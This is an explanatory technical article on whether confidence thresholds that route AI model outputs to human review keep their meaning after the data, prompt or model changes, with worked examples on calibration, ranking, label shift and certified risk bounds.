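# Do confidence thresholds for deferral keep their meaning after transfer to new data or a new model?

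## What does a confidence threshold promise?

A confidence threshold is the minimum confidence an AI model must have in an answer for the system to release it without review. Below the threshold, the system sends the case to a person or a stronger model. Chow derived optimal rules of this kind in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). Operators usually choose the threshold using one dataset and one version of a model, then keep it when the data change or someone fine-tunes the model. Whether the threshold keeps its meaning after such a change depends on what it was meant to guarantee.

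A company might use a language model to answer support tickets. The model drafts a reply to each ticket, and the software gives the draft a confidence score between 0 and 1. Replies that score 0.9 or more go straight to the customer, and a member of staff handles the other tickets. This is a deferral rule with a threshold of 0.9. *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a small model for automated decisions, distinguishes deferral from abstention, in which "I don't know" is one of the answers the model can choose. A model learns to abstain during training, whereas the operator adds deferral afterwards and can move the threshold at any time without changing the model.

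### Measuring the rule on ten tickets

Suppose the company later finds out which of ten replies were right. Five had a confidence of 0.9, and four of those were right. The other five had 0.6, and two of those were right.

Coverage is the share of cases the model handles itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. With $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, $\tau$ for the threshold and $N$ for the number of cases,

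$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i: p_i\ge\tau\}}{N},\qquad \mathrm{Risk}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i: p_i\ge\tau \text{ and answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}}{\#\{i: p_i\ge\tau\}}.$$

At a threshold of 0.9, the model handles five of ten tickets and gets one of the five wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises coverage to 100% and selective risk to 40%. Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows all the trade-offs between coverage and risk that are possible with a given score.

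Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers with 0.8 confidence, 80% are right. The ticket model is overconfident, since its 0.9s are right 80% of the time and its 0.6s only 40%. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps over groups $B_m$ of similarly confident answers, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| = 0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.2=0.15.$$

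The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1N\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2=\frac{4(0.01)+0.81+2(0.16)+3(0.36)}{10}=0.225.$$

Ranking is how well the score puts right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

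$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(p_{\text{right}}>p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\Pr(p_{\text{right}}=p_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Pairing each of the six right tickets with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right ticket scores higher in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong ticket scores higher in 2. Counting each tie as half gives 17/24, or about 0.71. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

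These measures come apart as soon as somebody changes the numbers on the same ten tickets:

| Confidence on the two groups of tickets | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Coverage at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 | 0% |
| 0.6 on every ticket | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0% |

Moving from the top row to the middle one fully repairs calibration without changing the ranking. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves more generally that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUROC and the whole risk-coverage curve unchanged. The operator can reach the same combinations of risk and coverage as before, but at different thresholds. Miscalibration and poor ranking therefore need separate names, since a few labelled cases will often correct confidence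 that no longer matches accuracy, but no choice of threshold can help confidence separate right answers from wrong ones once it has stopped doing so.

A score that repeats the average accuracy for every case, like the one in the bottom row, is perfectly calibrated according to ECE but useless for deciding which tickets to hand over. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) also points out this weakness. The Brier score reflects the difference because it equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit called resolution for groups whose accuracy differs from the average, plus a constant set by overall accuracy. For the top row, that is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240. For the bottom row, the penalty and the credit are both zero.

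Real models show the same pattern. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 factual and mathematical questions. Agreement among repeated answers had twice the resolution of confidence that the models stated in words (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but only because it stayed close to the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 0.5 after calibration, so a rule with a threshold of 0.9 would have sent every question in those nine to review.

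High accuracy doesn't guarantee good ranking either. In Shen's tests, Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of a set of school science questions correctly, but its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.509). With weaker ranking, people have to review more cases to reach the same reliability. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that audit hospital records and pass doubtful verdicts to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify for an overall reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%.

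### Where the confidence score comes from

A language model does not come with one confidence gauge. The operator has to build one, and there are several ways to do it.

The most direct confidence score is token probability. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73. Because multiplying lowers the scores of long answers, many people use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.9 for the same answer. If the threshold lies between these two scores, the reply goes to the customer under the geometric mean but to staff under the product. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes a variant that asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the word "true" as the score.

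An operator can measure confidence by the agreement among sampled answers, without access to the model's internals. If the operator asks the same question ten times and eight answers match, the score is 0.8. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing before measuring how much they vary. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage takes less compute. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds verbal hedges such as "probably", which the researchers map to numbers.

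Finally, the operator can train a separate classifier to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct, using answers already marked right or wrong. Kamath, Jia and Liang did this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), with a small classifier that used the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest answer probabilities. Others train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

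These four measures are closer to four different quantities than to four readings of the same one. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.086) between raw stated confidence and the signals from sampling and probes. They also found that stated confidence varied across three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25. In the numerical format, 87% of responses gave a confidence of 90 or higher, yet the models passed on more than a quarter of those same questions when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. Under that scoring, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure would have answered.

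### Three ways to choose the number

The 0.9 in the ticket example could have come from a cost calculation, a limit on errors, or the number of staff on shift. The code would look identical in all three cases, but the rule would guarantee something different in each.

**The cost rule.** Say that reviewing a ticket costs 2, a wrong reply costs 20, and the reviewer is always right. Sending a reply that is right with probability $p$ costs $20(1-p)$ on average. The company should therefore defer when

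$$20(1-p)>2,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p<0.9.$$

In general, Chow's rule sets the threshold at one minus the ratio of the cost of review to the cost of an error. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that also subtracts the reviewer's expected errors. The rule only makes sense if a correct answer costs less than a rejection and a rejection costs less than a mistake, an ordering given in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021).

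The cost rule treats the score as a probability, so it guarantees the lowest average cost only if the scores are calibrated, at least around the threshold. On the ten tickets, the five replies scored 0.9 are wrong one time in five, so the expected cost of sending each one is 4, double the cost of review. Following the rule costs 20 for the one error and 10 for five reviews, a total of 30. Without the automation, the company would have reviewed all ten tickets for 20. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of classifiers for remote-sensing images, makes the point formally for Chow's rule, which stops giving the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the estimated probabilities contain errors.

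Ranking matters here too, because it affects how much the rule saves. With the calibrated scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the rule correctly sends everything to review and saves nothing. A score that put all six right replies above 0.9 and all four wrong ones below it would have reduced the bill to 8.

**The risk target.** Costs are often hard to state. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of putting a cost on an autopilot disengaging. They propose choosing a tolerable error rate instead and finding a threshold that meets it. The operator collects labelled cases that the model has not trained on, measures selective risk at each candidate threshold, and takes the lowest threshold that stays within the limit, because that leaves the most work to the model.

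This procedure does not require calibrated scores. The scores could run from 0 to 1 or from 200 to 800, because the operator uses the labels to measure the error rate above each cut-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the largest output of an image classifier's final layer as the score. Whether that output should be treated as a probability was already in dispute, but they needed it only to rank the images roughly by how likely the classifier was to be right.

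A threshold chosen to meet an error target limits only the average error rate across the tickets the model handles. If 90 tickets have a well-calibrated confidence of 0.99 and 10 have 0.6, a model that handles all of them makes about 4.9 errors per 100 tickets. A threshold of 0.6 therefore meets a 5% target, even though the model gets 40% of the least certain tickets wrong. The cost rule above would have deferred those ten. Error rates can also vary this widely between groups of customers. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) stress in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* that a limit on the overall error rate does not control the rate in any one subgroup. If the ten uncertain tickets are all refund requests, customers seeking refunds bear about 4 of the 4.9 expected errors.

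There is also luck to deal with. If 100 labelled cases clear the threshold and 5 are wrong, the measured risk is 5%, but the true rate may well be higher. A certified threshold allows for this by comparing the target with a statistical upper bound in place of the measured rate. The standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, the error rate $b$ so high that $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ cases would turn up only with a small probability $\delta$:

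$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

With 5 errors in 100 cases and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 10.2%, so the operator could certify a target of 11% but not 5%. Searching over many thresholds needs a further correction, because one of them may look good by chance. Shen divides $\delta$ by the number of candidate thresholds. As in Geifman and El-Yaniv, the guarantee is then that the probability of the true selective risk exceeding the target $r^*$ is below $\delta$.

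The method worked well in their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network was right on about 93.5% of the images. Using roughly 5,000 labelled images and a $\delta$ of one in a thousand, they asked for an error rate of at most 2%, and the procedure returned a threshold with a bound of 1.99%. On new images, the network then handled 84.7% of cases with an error rate of 1.5%. Language models do much worse when the threshold is applied to the confidence they state. Shen tried 22 combinations of model and task, with 200 labelled questions each, and could certify a 20% error rate for only three and a 10% rate for none. When the procedure cannot certify the requested rate, it returns no threshold and the model defers every case.

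The certificate does not need good ranking to be valid. A random score would still yield a true statement about risk, but the rule would let the model handle nearly everything or nearly nothing; good ranking increases coverage. Validity does require labelled cases drawn independently from the population on which the rule will run, and Shen says plainly that the certificate is void once the distribution shifts. To protect the evidence, Chatrath and colleagues add the requirement that the rule be chosen on one set of cases, frozen, and tested on another. If the rule fails and is adjusted on the test cases, the next attempt needs new ones.

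If a score is calibrated, a threshold on it gives a risk limit without fresh labels. At a threshold of 0.9, accuracy on the cases the model keeps is at least 90%, because each of those cases has a confidence of at least 0.9. Shen describes this accuracy as near 90%, but it can be higher. However, establishing that the score is calibrated on the cases at hand also requires labels.

**The review budget.** Suppose a thousand tickets arrive each day and staff can read 200. The company sorts the tickets by confidence and defers the lowest fifth. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* recommends this method when reviewer speed is the bottleneck. Setting the cut-off requires a sample of recent scores, but no labels or calibration. Scores can tie. If confidence is measured by agreement among ten sampled answers, it takes at most ten values, so a hundred tickets may fall exactly on the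 cut-off, and the company then has to choose at random which of them to defer.

This rule fixes the workload but doesn't limit errors. If the model gets worse and the 800 replies it sends contain 160 mistakes instead of 40, staff still see 200 tickets a day. If the company keeps a fixed numerical cut-off instead of recomputing it, the workload is no longer fixed either. A new model version with higher confidence scores overall will send fewer tickets to staff, whether or not its accuracy justifies those scores.

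Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all three aims lead to the same kind of rule when the true probabilities are known: accept a case if its chance of error is below some cut-off, and reject it if above. The cost rule's cut-off depends only on the costs, whereas the cut-off for a risk target or a review budget depends on the mix of cases as well as the target or budget. A cost-based threshold could therefore in principle stay the same for a new population, provided the scores remained true probabilities there. A threshold chosen for a risk target or a budget might have to change even if the scores were perfect.

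### What the threshold is tied to

The meaning of a 0.9 threshold therefore depends on the model version, prompt, confidence score, case population and definition of "correct". Changing any of these transfers the threshold from the setting in which the operator chose it (the source) to a new one (the target).

The definition of "correct" is the easiest to overlook, because it can change even when the software doesn't. Chatrath and colleagues leave it to each workflow, and their example for the hospital audits requires a right verdict reached without a disqualifying fault in the procedure. In the ticket example, suppose the company decides that a reply must also follow its refund policy, and one of the four good replies at 0.9 breaks it. Selective risk then rises from 20% to 40%, although the scores and the threshold have not changed.

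Model versions change more visibly, but vendors tell operators little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Some product documentation does include a warning. On the *confidence score* page for QnA Maker, an older question-answering service, Microsoft told customers to retest their threshold after every update because new versions changed the scoring. OpenAI offers a moderation model that scores text and images for harmful content, and customers use the scores to route material to human reviewers. Its guide says that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that policies relying on the scores "may need recalibration over time". The model name in the guide ends in "latest", so the underlying model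 can change without any change to a customer's code.

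## Why can a threshold fail when only the cases change?

An operator can keep the model, the prompt and the threshold exactly as they were and still see the error rate rise, because selective risk is an average over whichever cases arrive. Write $S$ for the confidence score and $\eta(s)$ for the share of answers with score $s$ that are correct. Then

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\tau)=\mathbb E\bigl[\,1-\eta(S)\,\big|\,S\ge\tau\,\bigr],\qquad \eta(s)=\Pr(\text{correct}\mid S=s).$$

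To compute it, take each case above the threshold, look up how often answers with that score are wrong, and average the results.

New cases can change how often each score above the threshold occurs, or they can change $\eta$, the accuracy at each score. Often they change both.

### More hard cases

Suppose the company that automates its support tickets receives easy password resets and hard billing disputes. The model's confidence clears the threshold on 90% of the password resets, and 4% of those replies are wrong. It clears the threshold on 50% of the billing disputes, and 20% of those replies are wrong. The company chose its threshold when 70% of tickets were easy. Then it raises its prices, and the share of easy tickets falls to 30%.

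| Per 1,000 tickets | 70% easy, 30% hard | 30% easy, 70% hard |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tickets the model handles | 630 | 270 |
| Hard tickets the model handles | 150 | 350 |
| Expected wrong replies | 55.2 | 80.8 |
| Coverage | 78% | 62% |
| Selective risk | 7.1% | 13.0% |

The model's accuracy on each kind of ticket has not changed, but a company that promised an error rate of at most 10% is now breaking that promise.

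Whether the scores have also lost their meaning depends on how well they distinguish easy tickets from hard ones. Say the threshold is 0.75, every accepted reply to an easy ticket scores 0.96, and every accepted reply to a hard one scores 0.80. Both scores match the actual accuracy before and after the change. The average confidence of the accepted replies falls from 0.929 to 0.870, so the operator can calculate the new error rate from the scores without labelling anything. A threshold based on costs still works, and selective risk stays within the 25% that a calibrated threshold of 0.75 allows, whatever mix of tickets comes in.

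Suppose every accepted reply scores 0.93, whether the ticket is easy or hard. Under the old mix, 92.9% of these replies are right, so the score is almost perfectly calibrated. Under the new mix, 87.0% are right, but the score is still 0.93. Nothing has changed within either kind of ticket, but the 0.93 reflected average accuracy across the two kinds, and their proportions have changed. Without labels, the only sign the operator would see is the fall in coverage.

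A change in the mix of cases can also give reviewers too many alerts to handle. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The alert threshold stayed at 6 while hospitals cancelled elective surgery and COVID-19 patients arrived, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The researchers didn't check whether the alerts were right, so this is evidence about workload only. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses reported too many of them.

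*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a new group of patients in which almost no score reached the alert threshold of 0.72, although ranking and calibration were both intact.

### When one label becomes rare

Label shift is a change in how common each correct label is, while cases with a given label look the same as before. *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance* (Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje, 2018) gives the example of flu. Its symptoms are the same all year, but a person who has them is much more likely to have flu during flu season.

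The effect on a threshold is easiest to calculate with odds. Take a content filter that operators calibrated on a site where half of all posts were harmful, and a post that the filter scores at 0.9 for "harmful". Bayes' rule says

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{harmful}\mid s)}{\Pr(\text{harmless}\mid s)}=\frac{\Pr(s\mid\text{harmful})}{\Pr(s\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{harmful})}{\Pr(\text{harmless})}.$$

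A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. On the original site the last factor is 1, so the middle factor, the likelihood ratio, must be 9. Under label shift that ratio stays at 9, because harmful and harmless posts each keep the same distribution of scores. On a site where a tenth of posts are harmful, the last factor is 1/9, so the odds are 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. To be 90% sure on the new site, the operator would need a likelihood ratio of 81, which corresponds to a score of about 0.988 on the old scale.

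The same arithmetic makes confident "harmless" verdicts more accurate. Suppose the filter removes posts that score 0.9, leaves up posts that score 0.1, and sends everything in between to moderators. Of the harmful posts, 45% score 0.9 and 5% score 0.1. Of the harmless posts, 5% score 0.9 and 45% score 0.1.

| Per 1,000 posts | 500 harmful | 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed (share really harmful) | 250 (90%) | 90 (50%) |
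| Posts left up (share really harmless) | 250 (90%) | 410 (98.8%) |
| Coverage | 50% | 50% |
| Selective risk | 10% | 10% |

Half of the removals are now mistakes, but coverage and selective risk have not changed. Among accepted cases, this filter gets 10% of harmful posts and 10% of harmless posts wrong, so its overall error rate is 10% for any mix of the two. Few real filters are this symmetrical, but an audit that checks only the overall error rate can miss a large change in how often one of the verdicts is correct.

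A model that writes free text has no short list of labels, but the same calculation works if the two labels are "right" and "wrong". Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions in the source and 50% in the target, and that right answers receive the same spread of scores in both places, as do wrong ones. Under this pure label shift, the overall odds of being right fall from 4 to 1, so the odds at a score of 0.9 fall from 9 to 2.25. Only 69% of those answers are right, so the scores are no longer calibrated. AUROC, which measures ranking, does not change because it compares a random right answer with a random wrong one, regardless of how many there are of each.

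A change in label frequencies is also unusually easy to correct for. Shrikumar and colleagues use an existing method that estimates the new frequencies from unlabelled cases and adjusts each calibrated probability to match. They point out that a threshold found by trial and error on the old data has no such correction, and may no longer be the best one when the frequencies change.

### One triage rule in three hospitals

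Smart Triage is a formula for sorting sick children when they arrive at a hospital. It uses nine signs, such as temperature, heart rate and pallor, to estimate the probability that a child needs admission for at least a day. Children above 40% are classed as emergencies, those at 8% or below as non-urgent, and the rest as priority. Mawji, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Smart triage*, fitted the formula to 1,612 children in Jinja, Uganda. Kigo, Kamau and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*, applied the same formula and thresholds at two Kenyan hospitals, Mbagathi and Kiambu, where far fewer children needed admission.

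| | Jinja (source) | Mbagathi | Kiambu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who needed admission | 22.6% | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Needed admission, among "emergency" children | 69% | 29% | 30% |
| Flagged as emergencies, among children who needed admission | 60% | 60% | 37% |
| Flagged as emergencies, among the other children | 8% | 14% | 4% |
| Needed admission, among "non-urgent" children | 5.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

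Ranking held up fairly well, but in Kenya an emergency flag was right three times in ten, down from seven in ten.

The odds rule shows how much of this the lower admission rates can explain. In Jinja, the odds that a child needed admission were 0.29 overall and 2.24 among flagged children, so a flag multiplied the odds by 7.7. If a flag had also multiplied the odds by 7.7 at the other two sites, 43% of flagged children at Mbagathi and 27% at Kiambu would have needed admission. The actual figures were 29% and 30%.

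The label-shift calculation agrees with the Kiambu result only by coincidence. Under pure label shift, the formula would still have flagged 60% of the children who needed admission and 8% of the others. At Kiambu both shares fell by roughly half, and the effects of the two changes nearly cancelled. At Mbagathi the formula flagged the expected share of the children who needed admission but almost twice the expected share of the others. Kigo and colleagues attribute the overestimated risks partly to the lower admission rates and partly to malaria. Jinja is in a malarial area, malaria causes anaemia, and pallor is one of the nine signs. The Kenyan hospitals are in an area without local transmission, so the children who needed admission there didn't look like the ones in Jinja.

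The 8% threshold is more like a deferral rule, since it decides which children can safely wait. Its selective risk, the share of "non-urgent" children who needed admission, fell from 5.1% in Jinja to 1.6% in Kiambu, Kenya, mainly because fewer children were seriously ill. A manager who tracked only this measure would see an improvement, even though the rule missed 19% of the children who needed admission in Kiambu (21 of 112), compared with 9% in Jinja.

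### When the same score means a different accuracy

Label shift changes $\eta$ by an amount that can be calculated from the new frequencies. Conditional shift, in which answers with a given input or score become more or less likely to be right, has no such formula in general. If a software company moves a setting to another menu, customers will ask the same questions and the model will give the same directions with the same 0.9 confidence, but the directions will be wrong. Monitoring the tickets or the scores would not reveal the problem, because both have the same distribution as last month. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, note that a shift in inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient as a predictor of accuracy. In the software example, accuracy falls without any shift in inputs. Inputs can also shift without affecting accuracy, since tickets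 about a new product may look entirely different and be just as easy.

New equipment can also change how scores relate to accuracy. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI system on 22,673 breast X-rays from a Swiss screening programme. The system scores each examination from 0 to 100, and the best single threshold for the whole programme was 23. At that threshold, it flagged 23.5% of examinations on Siemens machines but only 5.0% on Philips machines, and it caught 91% of the cancers on Siemens machines and 66% on Philips. Label shift cannot explain these differences, because cancer was about equally common among women examined on Siemens machines (6.3 per 1,000) and Philips machines (6.1 per 1,000).

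If a clinic let the system clear every examination scoring below 23, the study's counts suggest that about 0.8 in 1,000 cleared women would have cancer if their images came from a Siemens machine, and about 2.2 in 1,000 if they came from a Philips. The Philips estimate is rough because it rests on 35 cancers. Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 recovered part of the loss, raising the share of cancers caught to 77%. The Siemens machines, at their own best threshold of 37, still reached 88% with only half as many flags again, so the scores may also separate cancers from healthy tissue less well on Philips images.

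### What can be proved about transfer

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, study the transfer problem for language models that act as judges, scoring whether another model's answer is correct. An operator fits a recalibration map, which converts the judge's raw scores into probabilities, on one task and then uses it on another. Their theorems apply to any confidence score.

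Like Shen, they prove that a strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged, because it never reverses a pair of scores or creates a tie. The result holds for every domain, source or target, so recalibrating on the source with such a map neither improves nor worsens ranking on the target.

To correct the risks that Smart Triage overestimated at Mbagathi, Kigo and colleagues lowered the constant in its formula from −32.888 to −34.393, which divides every child's odds by 4.5. The old 40% threshold corresponds to about 13% on the new scale. With a threshold of 13%, the corrected formula flagged 458 children, compared with 463 before the correction. If the hospital had corrected the risks but kept the 40% threshold, only children with an old score of 75% or more would have counted as emergencies.

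A model can rank cases well no matter how miscalibrated its scores are, so good ranking doesn't show that a threshold still works. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google system at two London screening services in 2023 and 2024, with thresholds based on images from around 2016. AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and new images. But the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had to reset both thresholds.

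A threshold can fail on new cases even if the model is right about as often as it was on the old ones. Afrin and Shihab construct an example in which half of the cases score 0.25 and half score 0.75, in the source and in two possible targets. The source scores are calibrated, so a quarter of the low-scoring answers and three quarters of the high-scoring ones are right, and overall accuracy is 50%. The first target is identical to the source. In the second, three quarters of the low-scoring answers and a quarter of the high-scoring ones are right, so overall accuracy is again 50%.

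The accuracy gap between source and target is therefore zero in both cases, but the calibration error is 0 in the first target and 1/2 in the second. A rule that accepts scores of 0.75 would have the same coverage in both targets, but a selective risk of 25% in the first and 75% in the second. No threshold helps in the second target, since accepting every case still gives a 50% error rate.

The point holds even without a complete reversal, which is unlikely in practice. If answers at both scores were 50% accurate, the gap would still be zero, the calibration error would be 1/4, and the score would carry no information about which answers are right.

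An operator can learn something about calibration from the accuracy gap by combining it with the scores. Calibration error is always at least as large as the difference between overall accuracy and average confidence. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% while average confidence falls only from 0.80 to 0.75, the calibration error on the new cases is at least 0.15. But a small difference doesn't guarantee a small calibration error. In the reversed target, accuracy and average confidence are equal even though the scores are miscalibrated.

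Measuring accuracy on the new cases requires labels. Afrin and Shihab prove that without assumptions about how inputs and scores relate to correctness in the target data, no method that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee a calibration error below 1/4.

The proof uses two hypothetical worlds in which every new case has the same input and the same score. A quarter of the answers are right in the first world, and three quarters are right in the second. An operator who sees only the old labelled data and the new unlabelled cases cannot tell the two worlds apart, so any method must produce the same probability in both. If it produces 0.25, it is correct in the first world but off by 0.5 in the second. The best compromise is 0.5, which is off by 0.25 in each world, because any other number is off by more in at least one of them.

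The figure of 1/4 depends on the choice of worlds. If every answer is wrong in one world and right in the other, the same reasoning gives a floor of 1/2. A better method cannot remove this floor, because the data don't contain the missing information. Operators can add it only by labelling some of the new cases or by assuming that something about the old ones still holds.

### Reusing the old labels

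The best-known assumption of this kind is covariate shift: different inputs arrive, but an answer to any given input is as likely to be right as it was before. The operator can then reuse the old labelled cases, counting each one more heavily if its kind has become more common. Let $w(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$ in the target divided by its frequency in the source. For any loss $\ell$ that depends on the score and on whether the answer is correct ($Y$),

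$$\mathbb E_{\text{target}}\bigl[\ell(S,Y)\bigr]=\mathbb E_{\text{source}}\bigl[w(X)\,\ell(S,Y)\bigr].$$

This importance-weighting identity holds because multiplying by $w(x)$ replaces the old frequency of each input with the new one, and everything else in the average is the same for the old and new data.

In the ticket example, easy tickets fell from 70% to 30% of the total, so each old easy ticket gets a weight of 3/7. Hard tickets rose from 30% to 70%, so each old hard ticket gets a weight of 7/3. Out of 1,000 old tickets, the model handled 630 easy ones with about 25.2 errors and 150 hard ones with about 30. After weighting, these become 270 easy tickets with 10.8 errors and 350 hard tickets with 70, or 80.8 errors in 620 handled tickets. The true selective risk under the new mix is therefore 13.0%, which the company can calculate without labelling any new tickets.

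Afrin and Shihab state the three conditions. The probability of a correct answer given the input must be the same in source and target. Every kind of input in the target must also occur in the source. The score must be a fixed function of the complete input, including the random seed if the model uses one.

The first of these conditions fails when the company moves a setting to another menu. The tickets are the same as before, so every weight is 1, and the method returns the old error rate without indicating that it is out of date. The overlap requirement fails if a clinic calibrates its system only on Siemens images and then buys a Philips machine, because there are no old Philips cases to count more heavily.

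Thin overlap is a problem even when the identity holds. Suppose hard tickets made up 1% of the old cases and make up 70% of the new ones. A set of 1,000 old labelled tickets would include ten hard ones, of which the model handled about five, and each would get a weight of 70. The estimated selective risk is 1.7% if none of those five replies was wrong, 13.0% if one was, and 24.3% if two were. The formula is correct on average, but here one label changes the estimate by more than ten percentage points.

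For text, overlap depends on how the operator describes the inputs, since two customers almost never write the same ticket word for word. On real language tasks, Afrin and Shihab found so little overlap in the wording of source and target questions that weighting made no difference. Describing tickets only by topic would create more overlap, but the operator would then have to assume that tickets on a given topic are as hard as before and receive the same scores, a stronger assumption than the one about individual tickets.

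## What happens when a threshold is carried to a new dataset or prompt?

Researchers can test transfer directly by choosing a threshold on one set of labelled cases, freezing it, and counting the errors on a different set. A common statistic, coverage at a given risk, is the largest share of cases a model could handle while keeping its error rate under some limit. It is an easier test because researchers use the test labels to pick the best threshold. Kamath, Jia and Liang used it in 2020 on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. A model could answer 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy using their trained classifier's scores, compared with 48% using the model's own probabilities. The classifier therefore ranked the answers better, but the result doesn't show whether a threshold chosen beforehand would have achieved 80% accuracy.

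### One threshold, nine new settings

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, froze thresholds for models that choose from a numbered list, such as the departments to which a company might route a ticket. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on four tasks: sorting news articles, judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions and answering school science questions. They also applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw option scores by one fitted number to make its confidence less or more extreme.

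To set the threshold, they used labelled cases from these four tasks and from two others included to simulate change. A candidate threshold passed if the 90% Clopper-Pearson upper confidence bound on its selective risk was below 10%. They tested the candidates from strictest to loosest and stopped at the first failure. This fixed order removes the need to correct for the number of candidates, because the procedure can select a threshold that is too loose only if it wrongly passes the first such threshold it reaches. The chance of that is at most 10%.

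The frozen threshold was then tested in nine new environments. Three covered new subjects: bank customers' queries, tweets about finance, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions. In a fourth, half of the users' requests fitted none of the 15 listed purposes, so the right choice for those requests was "none of the above". Two more contained news articles with some topics much rarer than before. The last three used familiar questions but rotated the options, reworded them, or added a wrong option that nearly duplicated another. Running each environment with three random seeds gave 27 tests per model. A test counts as a violation if the measured selective risk exceeds the 10% target.

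| What the rule reads | Qwen3-0.6B: violations | Mean risk | Coverage | Qwen3-4B: violations | Mean risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option | 15 of 27 | 16.0% | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 7.7% | 55.5% |
| Learned uncertainty score | 5 of 27 | 6.4% | 37.9% | 3 of 27 | 4.8% | 55.8% |
| Conformal prediction set | 14 of 27 | 24.5% | 53.6% | 9 of 27 | 12.1% | 73.8% |

The conformal rule builds a set of options meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and the model acts only when the set has one option. The 90% applies across all cases, including those with several options, so it doesn't limit the error rate among the single-option cases.

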